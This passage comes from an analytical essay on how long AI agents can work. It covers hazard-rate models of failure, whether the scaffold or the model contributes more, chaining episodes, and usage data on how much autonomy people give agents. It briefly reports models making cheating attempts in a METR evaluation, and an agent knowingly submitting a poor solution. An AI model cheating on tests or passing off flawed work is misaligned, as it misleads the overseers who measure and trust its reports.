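*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups, with matched amounts of computation, to measure how sharing work among several agents affects different kinds of task. On web navigation, where agents can explore different pages in parallel, a team without a central coordinator gained 9.2% over a single agent. On planning tasks in which each choice restricts the later ones, every multi-agent arrangement did worse, by 39% to 70%. Part of the loss arose because coordination used up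 a fixed budget, a limit that doesn't apply to an operator who can spend more. The losses in a chain could also be quite different, because its episodes may run one after another, whereas these agents worked as teams. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more agents will speed up every job.

### Does the risk of failure rise or fall?

So far, *p* has been the same at every step. If the risk of failure changes during a run, the choice between one long episode and several short ones affects the result even when nobody checks the work between episodes.

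The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work by doing it twice. His proposed answer makes the simplest assumption, that the risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. METR's 50% horizon *h* becomes a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*h*.

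Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its data at the time. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise.

If an agent's risk of failure is constant over time, splitting a task into episodes helps only if the operator can check the work between them. For an eight-hour task and an agent with a half-life of one hour, an operator who can judge only the finished product needs an average of 256 full attempts. An operator who can check each hour's work and repeat only that hour needs an average of two attempts per hour, or 16 one-hour attempts in total.

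In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new fit to METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall scale and κ determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's.

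Taken at face value, κ = 0.6 would count against chaining. A single agent would complete a task twice as long as its 50% horizon 35% of the time. Two fresh agents that each did half would succeed only 25% of the time, because the second would have to go through the early stage, when failure is most likely, again. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on economics of a s i agents* draws this conclusion and calls splitting a long plan among agents strictly worse than letting one agent retry.

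*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved in November that the data can't support that inference, because a horizon curve compares tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with constant risk within each task. On average, they would complete 72% of one-hour tasks. If the same constant risk applied to all tasks, that figure would imply a 7% success rate on eight-hour tasks. The agents would instead complete 29%, nearly all from the easier group. A researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the risk falls as a run goes on.

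Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao develops it by assuming that each task has a hidden difficulty that multiplies its risk throughout. Under that assumption, falling, constant and rising risk can all produce exactly the same curve of the type METR fits whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so better measurements of the curve could not distinguish them. METR's 2025 data lie mostly in that range, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

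Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the estimates suggested that the risk rises. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All of this also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and records of success or failure at the end of each task generally can't test that assumption.

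### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption with a simple arithmetic problem. The model starts with a single digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number on one list, adds the next number on the other, and reports the result. Zhao chose the numbers so that every value stayed between 0 and 9. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem.

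In the pilot, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the problem ended there, but got the same 24 steps right in 573 runs (72%) when the problem continued to step 48. Two more experiments with new problems confirmed the effect on this model, with gaps of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. In a fourth experiment, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and lengths of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 points.

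The request for more answers caused only part of the drop in accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens, although the model also wrote about 40% more. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists caused about half of the drop, and the request for more steps, together with a small change in wording, caused much of the rest. Even when Zhao wrote out each calculation in full, so that no step relied on an earlier result, accuracy on the first 24 fell slightly.

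Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step problem. The published figures imply that the model here got all 48 steps right in a single run at most 30% of the time. By a rough calculation, two chained 24-step runs would have done so at least about two-thirds of the time, even if nobody had checked the value passed between them. Zhao did not run such a chain, but on this task short episodes look better than long ones even without a vote or a test.

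This task is about as easy to restart as a task can be, though, because the operator already has the lists and only needs to pass one digit to the second run. That digit must be correct, because a run that starts from a wrong one can do all its arithmetic correctly and still report wrong values. Zhao therefore notes that restoring the short-task error rate in practice requires a verified intermediate value.

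A shorter context can hurt performance if it omits part of the state. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, mostly small or old, on tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster when the models saw a carried-over state and the most recent messages than when they saw the full history. Accuracy per step also dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Much of this drop may come from early errors that spoiled later steps, rather than from a rising risk of new errors, because the models rarely recovered from a mistake.

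None of this settles how real agents behave over days of work. Zhao tested two open models on one kind of arithmetic, with no tools and no way to check an answer. An agent on a software project can run its code, and what it learns in the first hour may make the second easier, so a restart could lose useful information. Zhao's experiments can't show how often that happens, but benchmark designers could find out with little extra work by building short and long tasks with the same opening and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

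## How much is owed to the scaffold and how much to the model

With MAKER's software, a small model that gets about one move in 450 wrong on its own made more than a million correct moves in a row, which suggests that long-horizon ability comes from the scaffold. But the model seems to matter too, because Carlini's loop could not produce a compiler for large projects with Anthropic's earlier models.

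### What "main source" could mean

Someone who calls the scaffold the main source of an agent's ability may mean that the agent would lose most of that ability without it. They may mean that the agent would lose less if an older model took the place of the current one. Or they may be dividing up past progress and giving scaffolds the larger share. An invented example shows why these claims can conflict. Suppose a company's agent has the following task horizons:

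| | Plain loop | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Better model | 4 hours | 20 hours |

If the company installs the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 2 hours and the model then adds 17. If it installs the model first, the model adds 3 hours and the scaffold then adds 16. The scaffold's share of the 19-hour gain is therefore 11% in the first order and 84% in the second, and the figures give no reason to prefer either order.

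Removing parts from the finished system doesn't show how much each contributed either. Without the scaffold the company loses 16 hours, and without the better model it loses 17. Those losses add up to 33 hours, although the whole gain was 19, because 14 of the hours depend on having both improvements and are therefore counted in both losses.

The Shapley value, a game theory convention for such cases, averages the gain from each part over every possible order of adding the parts. By this measure, the scaffold contributes 9 hours and the model 10. This divides the credit fairly, but the 9-hour gain is an average that no company would ever observe. The shares also depend on the unit. Measured in multiples rather than hours, the scaffold triples the horizon or multiplies it by five, depending on the order, which makes its share 37% or 54% on a logarithmic scale.

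In this example each improvement makes the other more valuable. But if the scaffold only made up for a weakness that the better model doesn't have, the bottom row might read 4 hours and 4 hours, and the scaffold would add nothing to the better model. Real scaffolds do some of both, so a benefit measured on one model may not hold for the next.

Model developers choosing a cap mostly need the right-hand column, because they decide which model to offer but usually can't make operators stick to a plain loop.

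### Scaffolds and the price of a result

The best statistical case for the scaffold's importance comes from *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT. The paper analyses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' accuracy and model-call costs on tests of programming, science and web browsing. The data cover 18 models and, for most tests, include both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for that test.

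In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so these switches cut the price by as much as roughly two years of such progress would.

To compare scaffolds with models across all the tests, they started from a simple regression:

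logit(accuracy) = *b* · log(price) + a constant for each test

The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, which means price and the choice of test accounted for about half of the variation in results. The researchers then refitted the regression twice, first with an extra constant for each model, then with an extra constant for each scaffold instead. The scaffold constants explained more of the remaining variation than the model constants did.

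They added the constants in stages because most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one test. In a regression without the test constants, a scaffold could have looked good only because its test was easy. The design still gives scaffolds an advantage, because a model's constant has to fit every test on which the model appears, while a specialised scaffold's constant can fit the peculiarities of a single test.

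The regression also compares agents at equal prices. A scaffold that halves the bill without solving more tasks therefore counts as an improvement, and when an expensive model solves more tasks, the regression attributes part of that gain to its price. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on the general scaffold they used as a baseline. Many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline with no tools. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may fit their tests too closely to do well elsewhere.

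The analysis's main limitation is that it measures price and accuracy, not task horizon. A scaffold that makes an agent a hundred times cheaper on short tasks may not help it complete long ones. A lower price still matters for chains of episodes, because an operator with a fixed budget can pay for a hundred times as many episodes.

The interaction in the invented example also occurs in the data. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, switching to a specialised research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another in the first scaffold had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the second. On a test of scientific programming, by contrast, a scaffold in which the model debugs its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate.

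Claude models did exceptionally well inside Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trains its models in that scaffold and adjusts the scaffold to its models, although they can't confirm this from their data. If so, even the two rows and two columns of the example are not independent, because part of what the model learned is how to work in one particular scaffold.

### Keeping the model and changing the scaffold

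In February 2026 a researcher at METR tested directly how scaffolds affect task horizon. METR takes most of its measurements with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Triframe adds steps before each action: one model run gives advice, several others propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. Many programmers doubted that these general-purpose scaffolds could match commercial products that companies had tuned for their own models.

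The researcher ran METR's tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then compared the results with METR's earlier ones. METR estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly even. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, so the results favored Triframe, but not strongly enough to rule out chance.

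The products could have performed worse because their token budgets were too small. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, with every scaffold. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so the researcher repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the horizon barely changed.

Some of the failures seem to result from running a product without its usual user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more, though no user was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The researcher thinks extra prompting against giving up early might help moderately, and OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor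 of two. Earlier METR trials with three other models had not shown major improvements either.

A result like this can rule out a very large difference but not a moderate one. All four scaffolds were good ones that gave the model tools, a loop and a budget of millions of tokens, so the test doesn't measure how much an agent would lose with no scaffold. Each attempt was also a single run, and no scaffold in the test kept starting fresh sessions from a handoff for days, as Carlini's did, so the result has little bearing on premise 1.

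Critics still think METR's chart misses some of what scaffolds contribute. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in what AI could do for programmers between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. METR replied that it had tested both scaffolds. Both positions can be right, because a programmer who checks in every few minutes may gain a great deal from a scaffold that makes checking in easy, while those features don't help an agent working alone on a METR task.

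Comparisons on newer models mostly agree with METR's. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave long AI research tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7-Code. Each model worked in Claude Code, in the open-source OpenCode and in its own developer's scaffold, which for Opus is also Claude Code. On the best of three attempts, no model's score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of three attempts varied somewhat more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, so the scaffold affected a model's consistency more than its best performance. The three models kept the same ranking throughout.

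*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised test of programming ability, reports an even smaller effect. Its developers ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold made a much larger difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, although GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

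That largely reconciles this result with the MIT analysis, since a measure that includes price picks up differences that a measure of success alone misses. The share of variance each factor explains also depends on how much the models and scaffolds in the sample differ. The three models were recent and similar in strength, which left little for the choice of model to explain. Including a model from 2023 would have made the model's share much larger, and including a scaffold without tools would have raised the scaffold's share. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks and found that the choice of model explained more than the design, though the design still mattered for any given model.

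METR used ReAct again in its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. A July 2026 eWeek article on that test adds a third estimate to the figures of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. It reports that the horizon was 71 hours when METR removed the cheating attempts from the data. The scoring rule thus changed the estimate at least sixfold, far more than METR had found from changing the scaffold of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. The scaffold may also affect the measured horizon indirectly, by influencing how often a model cheats.

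### A study with much larger effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on five models, after publishing predictions before any data was collected. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools. On the harder of two levels of GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, but that of GPT-5.5 by only 6.

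Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, the opposite held at the harder level, where Opus, the strongest, gained the most from structured scaffolds. On easier questions, Haiku, the weakest, had the largest gap.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop kept a web browser from its original version, while the other two used a web search service and a text editor, so some of the apparent effect of planning may come from better search. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, which may have increased the benefit of a scaffold that forces the model to plan. None of these problems applies to METR's comparison, and GAIA questions are much shorter than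 METR's longest tasks.

Total scores can also hide a scaffold's effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several scaffolds on two models and found few clear differences in how many tasks they solved. But the types of failure differed by scaffold, and the patterns were the same with both models. In Goose, most failures were reasoning errors. In OpenHands, they came from poor checking or running out of turns, and in OpenCode, from idle loops that lasted until time ran out. A cap on steps would therefore affect agents quite differently even if they had the same model and similar success rates.

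A scaffold does not always get better as its builders work on it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) held the model constant across successive versions of coding scaffolds and found that quality rose and fell with particular changes to the scaffolds.

### Notes that did not help

An obvious way to extend an agent's horizon is to give it a place to write things down. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested this with ten open models on 396 tasks, which would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours each. Each model tried every task three times in a ReAct loop and three times in the same loop with a notepad. The model could add a note at any point, and the scaffold put all the notes into the prompt at every later step.

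The score for each attempt was the weighted share of subtasks the agent completed. On tasks of more than half an hour, no model did better with the notepad. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.58. Khanal and colleagues classify six models as hurt and four as unaffected, but they count GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B as hurt and DeepSeek V3 as unaffected, though all three lost 0.03. Four models lost clearly more. Scores probably fell because writing notes used up steps and the growing notepad took up more and more of the prompt.

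This is good evidence against adding memory by default, but weak evidence against handoffs. The agents had the notepad in addition to the ordinary conversation history, and the scaffold stopped any attempt that had used 120,000 tokens of input, so what a model had made notes about was usually still in its context. In a chain, the notes replace the earlier history. The models were also all open, and most were well behind the leading models even then.

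The same paper recommends splitting long tasks and restarting the agent for each part. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, and the paper predicts that splitting would raise its success on long tasks to 92.9%. For Qwen3 30B, it predicts a rise from 34.3% to 75.8%. Khanal and colleagues did not test these predictions, and their arithmetic is wrong for a task in which every part must succeed. If a two-hour task consists of 24 five-minute parts and DeepSeek V3 completes each with a probability of 0.929, it completes all of them only 17% of the time, unless someone catches and repeats the failed parts.

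### Scaffold parts that a better model made unnecessary

Prithvi Rajasekaran's work at Anthropic, published in March 2026, shows how the division of labour between scaffold and model changes from one model to the next. His scaffold for building whole applications had three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the program in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and sent the generator a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one sprint of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

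Rajasekaran compared the full scaffold with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5. He gave each the same one-sentence request for a program in which users could design and play simple video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full scaffold produced a program with more features and a game he could actually play, though he soon reached a wall that his character could not jump over. The scaffold also cost more than 20 times as much, and he did not give the single agent the same budget, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more.

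He then looked for parts he could remove, reasoning that each part of a scaffold rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. When he cut many parts at once, the results got worse and he couldn't tell which part had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. He had already been able to drop context resets with Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, he also dropped the sprints that had divided up the job, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program.

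The planner stayed, because without one the generator attempted too little. The evaluator also stayed, but it now checked the work once at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. It still found serious gaps, such as a record button in the music program that switched on and off but captured no sound. The evaluator was a waste of money for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with work near the limit of the model's ability.

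These are one engineer's judgments of a few programs, so they don't measure how much each part contributed. They do show that a part's value can change with the model, which a single measurement would miss. Task splitting was important with one model and unnecessary with the next, released only months later. Rajasekaran still expects builders to use scaffolds as models improve, combining agents in new ways to attempt work that was previously out of reach.

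Other evidence supports both halves of this account. Results from a test of repairing real software bugs, which the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) brings together, show scaffolds making up for a weaker model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success ranged from 33.6% in one scaffold to 53.6% in another. With the newer Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 it ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. In a single scaffold, the move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised success from 49.0% to 73.2%. With the old model, then, a better scaffold was worth about as much as a better model, and with the new ones it was worth very little. (The newer range mixes two models, so it isn't a perfectly clean comparison.)

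On open-ended work, though, stronger models seem to gain more from a good scaffold. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), Hu and colleagues compared two coding scaffolds on ten models. With stronger models, the better scaffold's advantage shrank on bug repairs but grew on open-ended work across a whole code repository. Starace similarly found that, among Anthropic's models, the strongest benefited most on the harder questions. A scaffold adds little when a strong model can already do the task in a plain loop, but on a harder task it can make use of abilities that a weaker model doesn't have.

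*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that its scaffold helped most when agents failed because they could not work reliably over many steps, and less when the difficulty lay in a single ability such as visual perception, mathematics or algorithm design. The longest projects are likely to contain both kinds of difficulty. Better scaffolding could keep an agent working on the Linux kernel for a month, but the agent will not finish the project if one bug is too hard for the model.

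### Training a model to work longer

A model can also learn some of what a scaffold would otherwise supply. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines why a model that can reason about advanced mathematics would need simple strategies imposed from outside, and whether it could learn them. One possibility it considers is that a model would have to be larger to reproduce the whole loop than to carry out each call within it.

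In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model, which already had basic training as an agent, to work on long tasks. The main task was to read a machine-learning paper and reproduce its code, which can take 12 hours and fills many context windows. They recorded thousands of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cut the records into overlapping pieces short enough for the model to read. Each piece began with the task and the part of the record in which Claude read the paper, followed by one stretch of the later work. The model thus practised continuing a project with most of the middle missing, much as an agent must after a scaffold trims its context.

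After this training, the average attempt contained 733 model responses instead of 115. The score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Liu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in stages, allowing more time per attempt at each stage, which raised the score to 62.6. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model about ten times as large, scored 51.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose work the trained model had learned from, scored 69.8.

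These gains come from comparing training stages of the same model, so they are better evidence for the model's contribution than a comparison between products would be. But Liu and colleagues also changed the scaffold. They made the agent read the whole paper, improved the handling of errors when the context overflowed, and blocked the command for ending a task early in a run. Because of changes like the last one, an attempt can become longer because the software prevents the model from stopping, as well as because the model has learned to persist.

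A newer model can also save people time on the same task. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 on making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The result gives an estimate of the effect of replacing the model, though the pilot measured help to people rather than the horizon of an agent working alone.

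### Time as a third factor

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, varies how long the agent may work, which the two-by-two example leaves out. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, and human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours at a time, in Codex or Claude Code with automatic compaction. They could submit their work for grading along the way and improve it in response.

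For every model, the best score so far, averaged over all tasks, closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

Here *S*max is the ceiling that the score approaches, *t*mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With a *t*mid of 6 hours and a β of 1, an agent would reach two-thirds of its ceiling after 12 hours and 80% after 24. A best score can never fall, so some rise is built into the measure. Still, the same form of curve fitted smaller sets of runs that lasted 28 and 72 hours, so the agents were still making progress long after the first day.

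The model matters here too. Among leading models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents improved during a run roughly doubled every three months. Earlier work in a run also helped, since continuing one run gave better results than independent restarts with the same total time. This favours one long episode over several unconnected short ones, but not necessarily over short episodes linked by a good handoff.

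ByteDance's researchers, not the model or the scaffold, determined the length of these runs. They set it at 12 hours for the main experiment and allowed 72 hours on 18 of the tasks.

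## Who decides that an agent keeps running

Premise 2 is that people build the chains and keep them running. That was true of the compiler project and the Salesforce campaign, but in both cases researchers wanted to see how long agents could work. Most agent users have no such aim. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the fullest record of what they do, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude.

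### How long people let an agent work

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A turn is close to an episode, except that it may begin partway through a conversation. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

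The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If turn length depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped at each release, because users can switch to a new model immediately. (The curve is a seven-day average, which would blur a jump over a week but not over three months.) Anthropic therefore points to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as likely causes. Trust grows gradually as users see long jobs turn out well, and the company changes Claude Code every day.

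A sudden gain in a model's ability could still produce a smooth rise in turn length if users need weeks to discover what the new model can do. A change in the mix of users can also raise the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Suppose one in 200 of experienced users' turns lasts more than 45 minutes, and none of newcomers' turns do. If experienced users' share of all turns grows from 10% to 20%, the proportion of turns above 45 minutes rises from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. The 99.9th percentile then reaches 45 minutes even though nobody has changed their habits.

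Anthropic suggests that a change in the mix of users may also explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. It adds that people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Clock time is an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model can do the same work on its own in a shorter turn, and a slow test suite can lengthen a turn without the agent doing more.

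Users' settings are more direct evidence of who decides. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. These trends are consistent, because someone who approves every step can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and interrupt when it goes wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and some who turned off the permission requests may never have wanted them.

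Users interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, so Claude must have ended the rest itself, by finishing or by asking something. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The most common reason Claude stopped was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12%, and requests for approval 11%. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so the developer also influences when a turn ends. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

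In an ordinary session, then, the agent continues after each stop only because a person sends another message. Carlini's loop sent that message automatically.

The turn data leave out loops of that kind because Anthropic measured only interactive sessions. Even if the data had included the compiler project, it would have appeared as thousands of separate turns rather than one two-week project. The API data do contain traces of unattended agents. Claude, acting as classifier, rated automated health checks on computer systems, cryptocurrency trading and watching an inbox for urgent messages among the most independent kinds of action. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real. It also doesn't know how long those agents ran, because it can't reliably link API requests into sessions.

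In the API data, people also appear to supervise complex work less closely. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

All of this evidence comes from one company, and most of it is about programming. Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors can't check an agent's work as easily, so they may come to trust agents more slowly.

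### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a task horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures measure different things.

The comparison is weaker than that warning suggests, because the five-hour figure assumes a 50% success rate. If Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success is about a fifth as long, as was typical in METR's 2025 data, a user who wants that success rate should give it tasks that take a person about an hour. An agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would, so a 42-minute turn is already long for one. The 45-second median isn't much evidence of restraint either, since many requests are small.

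Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But models and software also improved during those months, so employees may have intervened less because Claude needed less help, rather than because they started giving it autonomy it could already handle.

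OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. The August figure is about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, which could come from one agent running around the clock for each person or from dozens of short runs in parallel. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model calls a day at public prices.

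OpenAI also looked at how often its researchers had to step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. The share that agents complete alone is growing quickly. A November report from OpenAI, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives these estimates:

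| Time the task would take a person | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | Completed without intervention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are estimates for one company's own staff, and a person may step in when the agent would have managed alone. Still, they make a large overhang on long tasks less likely. They also add to premise 2 that people extend what an agent achieves by correcting it partway through, as well as by restarting it. The contribution from these corrections is shrinking, and a growing share of long tasks needs a person only at the beginning.

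### Developers that sell the scaffold

Increasingly, the company that sets a per-episode limit also builds the scaffold that works around it, although the objection to such caps brings to mind an outside programmer doing the second job. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* announces a hosted service that supplies the scaffold, storage, permissions and scheduling, so customers no longer have to write a loop. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* recommends the service for tasks that run for minutes or hours, during which the customer can redirect or interrupt the agent. The service also recovers from crashes on its own.

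Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes scheduled deployments, which the company added in June 2026. The customer sets a schedule, and the service opens a new session at each scheduled time until the customer pauses or archives the deployment. The Japanese company Rakuten uses the feature to turn spreadsheets into weekly and monthly reports.

Claude Code has a similar feature called routines, which start on a schedule, on a request from other software or after an event on the code-sharing site GitHub. One example routine in Anthropic's documentation runs whenever a programmer merges a change to a code library, and makes the same change in a version of the library written in another language. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes Claude Code's background sessions, which are closer to ordinary use. A person starts each session, and it keeps running without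 an open terminal window until it finishes or needs an answer.

A schedule alone gives an agent a long run length, not a long task horizon. But a customer who uses Anthropic's scheduling to point every session at the same repository and task list has most of what kept the Salesforce campaign going.

OpenAI has gone further with consumer products. In 2025 Isa Fulford, who worked on the company's ChatGPT agent, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users started every task, but that the agent should in future act without being asked. ChatGPT Work, a later product, still begins with a goal from the user. It can work on a project for hours, according to the press report *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, and its scheduled tasks start on a timer or when an event occurs, even if the user is away.

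On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal assistants that OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can work around the clock towards the user's goals. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, gives the example of a Dot that, without being asked to watch the price, notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. In *Dots opens up*, the journalist Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a Dot on a phone and then, without typing anything else, receiving notifications about things it had spotted.

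Meta's rival product, Muse, came out three weeks before Dots. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user, running on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) for each person. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) says that Muse plans how to carry out a user's request and goes ahead once the user authorises the plan. A second agent, Sentinel, helps to keep Muse from doing anything online that the user hasn't approved.

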